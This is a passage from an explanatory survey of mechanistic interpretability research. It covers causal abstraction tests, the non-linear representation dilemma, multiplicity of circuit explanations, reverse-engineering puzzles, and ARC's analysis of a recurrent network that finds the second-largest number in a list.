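The number of arrows also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, although the two seemed equally complex. The smallest ρ-set has five arrows for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

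### What the proofs found

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. In an ideal ρ-set network, the right answer scores higher than the next-best answer by the same amount on every input, so the proof needs to run the ideal network only once. The proof then bounds how much the real network can differ from the ideal one.

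| Method | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as brute force. The earlier accounts gave no useful bound for any network. The matrix multiplication account didn't explain what the ReLU neurons do. The coset account allows many possible values for each neuron, so its proof had to assume the worst of them.

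Inspection showed that 45 of the other 55 networks departed from the ρ-set account in one of two ways. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have reached a poor solution. In others, some pairs of arrows had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, perhaps much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. The remaining ten or so fitted the account but had bounds below 95%. The averages imply that the bounds for the 45 were practically zero, so the bounds distinguished the networks that the account doesn't describe.

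This makes universality look weaker than either earlier account suggested. All 100 networks had neurons that each used only one representation and took one value per coset, but only about 55 networks combined these neurons in the way Wu and colleagues could explain.

A newer theorem helps explain what the networks share. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any finite group, training from random weights almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. They also prove a relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had observed in the permutation networks. The proof assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, that the training data include every pair, and that the logits are still small. The theorem describes each neuron separately,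 so it doesn't settle whether the neurons share a direction a, one of the ways Wu and colleagues' networks differed.

### The cost of a general account

Any two networks that learned the same task count as the same under a loose enough description. "This network adds modulo 59" is true of every network that learned the task, but it doesn't explain how they do it. McCracken and colleagues' template is much more informative, since it predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn and that it will tend to use exact cosets where they exist. But it doesn't predict which pairs of numbers will be hardest for a network. The pizza algorithm does, because the right answer's lead shrinks when two points are nearly opposite, whereas a torus network should have no such weak pairs. Predicting where a damaged network would fail would therefore require the more specific description.

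The permutation networks show roughly how large this trade-off is. The coset description fits all 100 of them but guarantees nothing about their accuracy, while the ρ-set description fits about 55 and guarantees an average accuracy of 91.7% for those. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that coset circuits, exact or approximate, are universal for all groups, and they cite Stander and colleagues' results in support. Even if that's right, it wouldn't mean that anyone understands how the networks work, since Wu and colleagues' networks all had coset neurons and the coset account still couldn't guarantee a single right answer. The conjecture has stronger support for modular addition, where McCracken and colleagues also have a formula for each neuron.

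### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another approach is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so the test creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then measures whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it came from or the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn each into the other.

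If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to its own parent only about half the time. The test converts the results into a score called *congruity*, which is 1 when the variant is closer to its parent half the time and 0 when it is always closer.

To check the score, the researchers hand-coded six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting programs and those that look for duplicates. The score therefore measures degrees of similarity. This seems more useful than a yes or no, since experts disagree about whether Pizza and the Clock are the same algorithm.

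The researchers also tested language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Others had already found by hand that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits to complete these sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, a researcher could analyse a small Pythia model and apply the result to a large one.

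The score still depends on what the researchers choose to ignore and how they measure similarity. To make the variants, they have to know which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and for the language models they relied on circuits that other people had found. A linear transformation can flatten a torus into a disc but can't turn the disc back into a torus, so this test would probably separate some of the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat as one family.

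## Can experiments show that an algorithm is the right one?

Comparing two networks can show that they share an algorithm without revealing what it is. To test a particular algorithm, researchers change a value in the algorithm and the matching value in the network, then check whether both give the same answer. If the answers match for every such change, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

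### Swapping values in a network and a program

A common test case is to decide whether two pairs of symbols are both equal or both unequal. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). One program compares each pair and then compares the results:

```
left   = (w == x)
right  = (y == z)
answer = (left == right)
```

Another stores the first symbol and leaves every comparison to the end:

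```
first  = w
answer = ((first == x) == (y == z))
```

Both programs are always right, so a network's outputs can't show which one it uses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small ReLU network that solves this task for zeros and ones. It also works for small whole numbers. Its first layer has four neurons: ReLU(w − x), ReLU(x − w), ReLU(y − z) and ReLU(z − y). The first two add up to the gap L between w and x, and the other two add up to the gap R between y and z. The later layers compute

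|L − R| − 0.99(L + R)

The answer is no if the result is above zero and yes otherwise. Two equal pairs give 0. If only the first pair is unequal, with a gap of 3, the result is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03. If both pairs are unequal, with gaps of 3 and 4, the result is 1 − 6.93 = −5.93.

To test whether the first two neurons store `left`, we run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, and overwrite those neurons in the base run with their values from the source run. We then make the same swap in the program. This is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching where an algorithm predicts the result. With base (5, 5, 2, 2) and source (1, 4, 3, 3), the two neurons change from (0, 0) to (0, 3), and the network's answer changes from yes to no. The first program predicts this, because `left` is now false while `right` is still true.

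| Base | Source | Network after the swap | Prediction if the neurons store `left` | Prediction if they store `first` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5, 2, 2) | (1, 4, 3, 3) | no | no | no |
| (5, 5, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 3, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (5, 8, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 3, 3) | yes | yes | no |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. For these three swaps, the accuracy is 100% for `left` and 33% for `first`. A proper test uses many pairs of inputs and every variable in the program. Since this task has only two answers, a score near 50% is no better than guessing.

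### Variables that don't line up with neurons

In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to store other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that answers yes only if two bits, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the coordinates of the point (p, q) rotated by 20°, and the network answers yes if these coordinates add up to more than 1.8.

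For p = 0 and q = 1, the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. For p = q = 1, they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stored p, copying its value from the second input into the first should make both bits 1. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs no. The swap works if we first rotate the point back by 20°, which makes its coordinates p and q. We can then replace p and rotate forward again, which gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs yes.

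Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose *distributed alignment search*, which finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation until the network's output matches the program's on as many swaps as possible.

They tried it on trained three-layer networks that solved the task with two pairs of symbols. In the first layer, the best rotation scored 100% for the program that computes both comparisons, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached 60%. The program that stores the first symbol scored about 50%. In the third layer, the program that computes both comparisons also scored about 50%, perhaps because the network had already combined the two results.

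A perfect score can still be misleading. In another experiment, the language model BERT predicted whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". A program with a variable for whether one word implies the other scored 100%. But the directions assigned to that variable could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT may have stored the two words there without yet comparing them.

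### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. If an explanation is right, each part of the network should be unaffected by certain differences between inputs. The researcher therefore replaces every part's activations with those from a randomly chosen input that the explanation treats as equivalent for that part, and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

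The hand-built network answers no for the input (5, 5, 2, 6). If the first two neurons store only whether the first pair is equal, we can replace their values with those from (1, 1, 8, 3), whose first pair is also equal. We can fill the other two neurons from (4, 7, 9, 3), whose second pair is also unequal. The gaps are then 0 and 6, and the answer is still no. If we wrongly thought the first two neurons stored the first symbol, we could fill them from any input that starts with 5, such as (5, 9, 1, 1). The gaps would then be 4 and 6, and the answer would wrongly become yes.

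In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that should matter if the explanation is right, and predict the network's new answer. Scrubbing is better at exposing whatever an explanation leaves out, because researchers change everything that shouldn't matter and predict that the network's behavior will stay the same. For example, they give neurons that supposedly do nothing values computed from completely random inputs.

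### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a simple kind of *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates activations into coordinates in which a researcher can look for the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They restrict the swaps to values that arise from actual inputs, as researchers do in practice, and assume that:

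- it is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on there being far more possible activations than inputs. It first gives the activations new coordinates, so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. The coordinate labelled `left` therefore contains enough information to work out whether w equals x, or anything else about the input.

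Swapping `left` between two inputs produces a mixture in which one coordinate identifies the source and the rest identify the base. This mixture never occurs in a normal run, so the map can translate it back into any activations that normal runs don't use. The proof uses ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Each answer has uncountably many such activations, so there are always enough.

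The map in this proof amounts to a huge lookup table of swaps and their required answers. The network only has to be able to produce each answer. A similar problem arises with physical systems, where Geiger, Harding and Icard recount how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that mapping a system's states to a program's states isn't enough to show that the system runs the program.

### High scores in untrained networks

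The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the task with two pairs of symbols, rotations again scored worse in the third layer, but the more complex maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so where the comparisons seemed to happen depended on the kind of map. The most complex map scored over 80% even in a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

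Another experiment used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. Each sentence stops before naming the recipient, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, complex maps scored 100% even before the models were trained. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched to them too.

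However, the score was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's own training data, so testing on new names would have revealed the problem with these maps. The program that stores the first symbol also stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. So in practice an algorithm can still fail the test, even with a fairly complex map.

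Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss information that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a high score is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Researchers have not agreed on a limit between these two extremes.

### When a linear map creates a false link

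Linear maps also have problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another direction in the activations, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for both words because they are singular. A linear map can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between the two. Replacing a "man" sentence's value on this coordinate with a "woman" sentence's value raises both original values by 1. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

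Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, because it uses one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated direction to change the output. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they report finding such features in real language models, for verb agreement and two-digit addition. Untrained networks don't account for these results, so a good score with a linear map is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023.

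### 45,543 interpretations of one small network

The same evidence can also fit many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

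They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed every way to label its neurons with logical operations that fitted the activations, finding an average of 535.8 per circuit and 45,543 in all. They also searched the network for places where either of two candidate algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

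As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four operations.

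These totals overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation, and many people would not. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from noise, so few swaps could distinguish two algorithms. But the problem extends beyond XOR. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

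There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. It is less clear how much the alternatives differ in what they compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits implement the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. However, the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable.

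Explanations that agree on familiar inputs may also disagree on new ones. Friedman and colleagues warned in 2023 that a simplified version of a network can match it on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar weakness in circuits, where replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can substantially change the result.

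### What each reply gives up

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest this when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly. This restriction rules out the lookup table in their proof, but it misses any variable stored nonlinearly, and parasite features can still pass the test.

Another option is to penalize a map for its complexity. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. The complexity needed for a high score can therefore help distinguish a model that has learned a task from one that hasn't. But this approach doesn't give a simple pass or fail, because nobody knows how much complexity is too much. Researchers never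 settled the same argument about *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations.

Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help much either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either part alone reproduces the network's answers, so there are two smallest explanations. Changing one part at a time does distinguish the right explanation from the others. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only A still predicts 0. Only the explanation with both A and B predicts the output correctly after every such change.

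This supports requiring an explanation to meet several criteria at once, although sometimes no explanation may meet them all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two criteria. A circuit should stay much the same across inputs for one task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and perceptron layers met the first criterion but not the second, because the circuits for unrelated tasks mostly contained the same perceptron layers. Circuits made of single neurons differed between unrelated tasks but varied too much across inputs for one task.

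The last reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Two explanations can also both be right because they describe a network in different amounts of detail, as some researchers argue about the Clock and Pizza. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Accepting all of those means giving up the claim that one of them is the network's algorithm. That may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but it is a large concession for anyone trying to reverse-engineer the network.

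### Puzzles that other people set

Researchers can also test their methods on networks they didn't choose. Stephen Casper was concerned that researchers tend to pick tasks that suit their methods. His *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two puzzles from 2023 in which solvers had to recover the secret rule used to label a network's training data. The right answer is also known for networks that Tracr compiles from a program, but those networks, unlike the ones in the puzzles, aren't produced by ordinary training.

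The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* how they found the rule. The network compared each image with a particular picture of a 1. Images very similar to that picture or to its negative belonged to one class, and the rest belonged to the other. Of the 200 neurons in one layer, 48 detected the 1, 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing.

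Their formula multiplied the two images pixel by pixel and added up the results, whereas Casper's rule added up the differences between pixels. If the picture of the 1 is pure black and white, the two measures differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. When they scrubbed all 200 neurons at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

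In an earlier test, the neurons that detect the negative were set to zero to switch them off, but their resting value was below zero, so the change moved almost every image into one class. Setting each neuron to its lowest value worked. Removing either group of detectors this way reduced performance to chance on the images that group was supposed to recognise and barely affected performance on the others.

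The second puzzle was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. The secret rule involved square roots, a power of 1.5 and a remainder, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover it. In their write-up, they argue that the network never learned the rule, but mostly memorised the shapes that the two classes make on a grid of all pairs and filled in the gaps from nearby points.

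They could still explain most of what the network did. Each number in a pair adds a stored amount to each of two totals, and the pair belongs to class 1 only if both totals are high enough. The amounts fill four lists of 114 numbers, which is far fewer than the 12,769 possible pairs but far more than the secret rule needs. After scrubbing based on this explanation, the network was right on 94.1% of pairs, down from 98.6%.

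Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't count the missing rule as a failure, because they wanted to learn what the network does and mostly had. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" but saw the result as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn programs. The missing rule hardly matters for a faithful explanation, since it describes how Casper labelled the data and not how the network works. But the result supports Casper's broader point, because a short rule existed and training didn't find it. Casper also notes that nobody explained why the network's mistakes were all near curved boundaries between the classes.

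### A hash function and a counting network

The trading firm Jane Street built a puzzle network by hand, with about 2,500 layers of weights, that output 0 for almost every text. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* follows one solver, a university student named Alex. The last two layers were fairly easy to read. For each of 16 bytes, they computed

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

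For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The network therefore output a 1 only if all 16 bytes matched a stored value.

The rest was much harder. Alex merged redundant neurons until about 75,000 of some two million were left, but automatic solvers still couldn't find an input that worked. Alex guessed that a puzzle designer would want a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which scrambles a text into a number of fixed length. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted this guess. Alex compared the network's values with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched. Alex found the hidden input, two English words, by trying combinations from a long enough word list.

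Alex identified the algorithm by guessing and checking, and only then matched the neurons to MD5's variables. On texts longer than 32 characters, the network gave the wrong hash because of a bug its designers didn't know about. "It computes MD5" was therefore true only for shorter texts, though the designers would also have described the network that way.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) is a series of small trained networks for people to reverse-engineer. The May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens*, is a two-layer attention-only transformer that counts how many different symbols occur in a string of ten. It has 9,600 weights and made no mistakes in testing. A programmer could solve the same task with one line of code that treats all ten symbols alike.

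The network doesn't treat them alike, according to the solution by ericenouen, in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*. It divides the symbols into four groups, each handled by a different head in the second layer:

| Symbols | How the network counts them |
| --- | --- |
| b | A head looks for b directly and adds one if it is there |
| f | Another head does the same for f |
| a, d, g, h | Later positions collect a record of which of these have appeared, and a head reads the record near the end |
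| c, e, i, j | Each one present weakens a head's attention to the start marker, which otherwise pushes the count down |

To test this, ericenouen replaced the output of each of these heads with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on strings that contained the head's symbols and stayed at 100% on strings that didn't. The wrong counts were too low by about the number of different symbols in the head's group. This is good evidence for the division into four groups. However, the network came from ordinary training, so there was no original program to check the solution against. The solution also doesn't explain why training divided the symbols this way.

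## What happens when the task has more inputs

The counting network in Bau Lab's puzzle reads ten symbols, and its solution needs a different rule for each of four groups of them. Testing whether extra inputs generally make an explanation longer is easier when the task stays the same and only the number of inputs changes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this possible in January 2026 by releasing its *AlgZoo* collection, which includes a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

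| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

The first of these is the two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers, since the smaller of two is also the second-largest. A programmer could solve all three versions with the same few lines of code that keep track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. But the trained networks become much harder to describe as the list gets longer.

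### Three numbers

The logits of a ReLU network are weighted sums of its inputs as long as no neuron switches on or off. The possible inputs therefore divide into *linear pieces*, each with its own weights. ARC explained the two-number network by checking all six of its pieces.

With three numbers and four neurons, there can be up to 110 pieces. The first number gives two, one for positive values and one for negative. For the second number, each neuron has a threshold at which it switches, and the four thresholds divide the range into five pieces. For the third, the order of the thresholds can also depend on the earlier numbers, which raises the maximum to 11. The maximum total is therefore 2 × 5 × 11 = 110.

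ARC didn't consider a piece-by-piece check good enough for this network, and shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries. A symmetry lets one calculation cover several pieces. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the two neurons' values and reverses the answer, so checking the three pieces with a positive first number also covers the other three. In a trained network, the matching weights are only roughly equal, so treating the symmetry as exact saves work but adds a small error.

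ARC estimated the three-number network's accuracy in two ways, using different sets of approximate symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as random sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to a full understanding by its other standard, surprise accounting.

### Ten numbers

For ten numbers and 16 neurons, the same counting method allows up to about 4 × 10³¹ pieces. The real number may be much smaller, but ARC gave up on checking pieces and instead looked for neurons whose values have a recognisable meaning.

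It started with two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, that take almost no input from the other 14. After rescaling, and with the weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow these rules when a number x arrives:

- new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
- new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or zero if there has been no positive number. This follows from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, where both sides equal a − b if a is larger than b, and zero otherwise. Suppose that N2 + N4 equals this maximum, M, before the network reads x. Then the new N2 is M, and the new N4 is ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M, so their sum is max(x, M), the maximum including x. The sum starts at zero, so it stays correct at every step. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

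Neurons 6 and 7 take their input almost entirely from these two and from x:

- new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
- new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

Let y be the number that arrived just before x. At this point N2 is the maximum of everything before y. By the same identity, the new N6 equals the *leave-one-out maximum* (the maximum of the whole list except y) with x subtracted from it. The new N7 equals the maximum of the whole list, also with x subtracted from it.

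Neuron 1 adds a further step:

- new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

Let z be the number before y. The old N6 is the maximum of the list without z, minus y, and the old N7 is the full maximum, minus y. Subtracting the old N7 from the old N6 cancels y, and adding N2 + N4 cancels the full maximum. The new N1 is therefore the maximum without z, minus x.

Here is what the five neurons hold as the list 4, 9, 2, 6 arrives:

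| Number read | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, adding back the latest number, 6, gives a full maximum of 9 from neuron 7 and a maximum without the 9 of 6 from neuron 1. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest number. So these values contain useful information for the task. (Because the maxima also include zero, they go wrong if fewer than two numbers are positive. This happens in about 1% of random lists of ten.)

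ARC continued the pattern by hand and built a network that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% of lists right.

### What the analysis leaves out

The five neurons were easier to explain because ARC could add them one or two at a time, with each taking input mainly from neurons ARC had already explained. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so there is no small group to isolate next.

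The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima are enough to solve the task, but it doesn't fill this gap, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The trained network can't be a neuron-for-neuron copy anyway, because it has only 16 neurons and the hand-built one has 22. The trained network may form some of the ten maxima in another way, or find the position without forming all of them.

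The formulas are also only approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how much the approximations matter. Small errors matter more in a recurrent network because each step's output is part of the next step's input. Suppose neuron 2 kept only 98% of the stored maximum at each step. If the first number was 2, the stored value would be down to about 1.77 after six more steps, and an input of 1.8 would then look like a new maximum. The structureless error in the Max-of-K networks was already enough to spoil proofs about a single layer of attention, and in this network errors can build up over ten steps. ARC reports that the errors get worse for the more complex neurons.

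By ARC's standard, the explanation is incomplete until it gives a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC has challenged other researchers to deduce an estimate from the weights that is as precise as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling 10,000 lists takes about 29 million multiplications. To rule out lucky guesses, the method has to work on average over noisy versions of the network. This network is one of the larger ones in ARC's *AlgZoo*, and ARC would consider success on most of those larger networks a major breakthrough.

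### Attempts by readers

Some readers of the *AlgZoo* release tried to explain the ten-number network themselves. One of them fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Leaving aside the contribution of the latest input, the formula for neuron n is

aₙ(δ) · M + bₙ(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest arrived. It fits with an R² of 0.992, so it accounts for about 99% of the variation in these activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. It agrees well with ARC's account. A leave-one-out maximum equals M unless the missing number is the largest, in which case it equals S. For neuron 6, the ideal coefficients are therefore a = 1 and b = 0 at every delay except one, where they swap. The formula also covers neuron 8, which ARC's account doesn't.

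However, the reader estimated the coefficients from the network's activations and could only partly explain how the weights produce them. The formula also doesn't explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Another reader, working on the position, replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. On these simplified lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. This is a little like how modular addition networks represent numbers as angles. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

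Both patterns occupy the same few directions in the hidden state, and removing almost any neuron sharply reduced the network's accuracy. This makes it hard to explain the network one neuron at a time. A neuron's value may depend both on how long ago a number arrived and on which of the two largest came first, so describing only one pattern will get the value wrong.

Someone replied asking whether this account could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then posted code for lists with two nonzero numbers, but not an estimate for ordinary lists. ARC has reported progress on related problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random problem, such as counting the solutions to random logic formulas. Those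 problems involve nothing learned in training, so the methods don't yet meet the challenge.

### How quickly linear pieces multiply

A recurrent network that reads ten numbers is in effect ten layers deep, and depth is the main reason it can have so many linear pieces. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that if every layer splits each existing piece into at least C parts, a network with L layers has at least C^L pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) constructs a network in which each layer of four neurons multiplies the number of pieces by four. Ten such layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce more than a million pieces.

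Ordinary networks may have far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Its experiments suggest the number stays far below exponential after training. This doesn't show that the total is small enough to check, because a line crosses only some of the pieces in a ten-dimensional space. But it does mean the theoretical maximum isn't good evidence that a particular network is complicated.

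The second reader's findings on ARC's network are also encouraging. The pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives, so the reader could combine many steps into a single linear operation for each pair of positions. With ten positions, the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy only 90 ordered pairs. But this analysis treats the other eight numbers as zero, and in ordinary lists they can switch neurons on or off.

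### Modular addition with more than two numbers

Modular addition is a useful comparison because researchers already have a short formula for two numbers. For k numbers, the natural extension scores each candidate c by cos(w(a₁ + … + aₖ − c)), where p is the modulus and w is 2π times the frequency divided by p. This formula is barely longer, but a network with one hidden layer may need many more neurons to compute it.

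Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, studied networks whose neurons raise their input to the kth power instead of applying ReLU. They proved that

2^(2k−2) · (p − 1)

neurons are enough to give the right answer the largest possible lead on the hardest inputs, for weights of a given overall size. They got this number by expanding the cosine into products. For two numbers there are four products of sines and cosines at each frequency, such as cos(wa₁)cos(wa₂). Two neurons can compute each one, because

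uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²] / 4

For three numbers there are eight products, and each takes four neurons:

uvw = [(u + v + w)³ − (u + v − w)³ − (u − v + w)³ + (u − v − w)³] / 24

For four numbers, there are 16 products with eight neurons each. Modulo 47 there are 23 frequencies, so the total is 4 × 2 × 23 = 184 neurons for two numbers, 8 × 4 × 23 = 736 for three, and 16 × 8 × 23 = 2,944 for four.

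In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller construction. It uses k + 1 products at each frequency instead of all 2ᵏ, with evenly spaced phases that make the unwanted terms cancel. (For two numbers, He and colleagues described a similar cancellation.) The number of neurons is then (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down.

| Numbers to add | Possible inputs modulo 47 | Neurons, Li and colleagues | Neurons, Marchetti and colleagues |
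| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,209 | 184 | 138 |
| 3 | 103,823 | 736 | 368 |
| 4 | 4,879,681 | 2,944 | 920 |

Both are upper limits on what the task requires, and Li and colleagues say theirs may not be the tightest. But some exponential growth is unavoidable with this approach, because writing a product of k variables as a sum of kth powers takes at least 2^(k−1) of them. Even so, the networks grow much more slowly than a lookup table, which gets 47 times longer with every extra number.

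Experiments fit the theory fairly well. When Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers, each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 23. Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks to add two to six numbers, with moduli from 2 to 22, and the width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as their theory predicts. Some narrower networks still performed well by learning partial solutions. The exact formula would not faithfully describe those networks, even though it describes the task perfectly.

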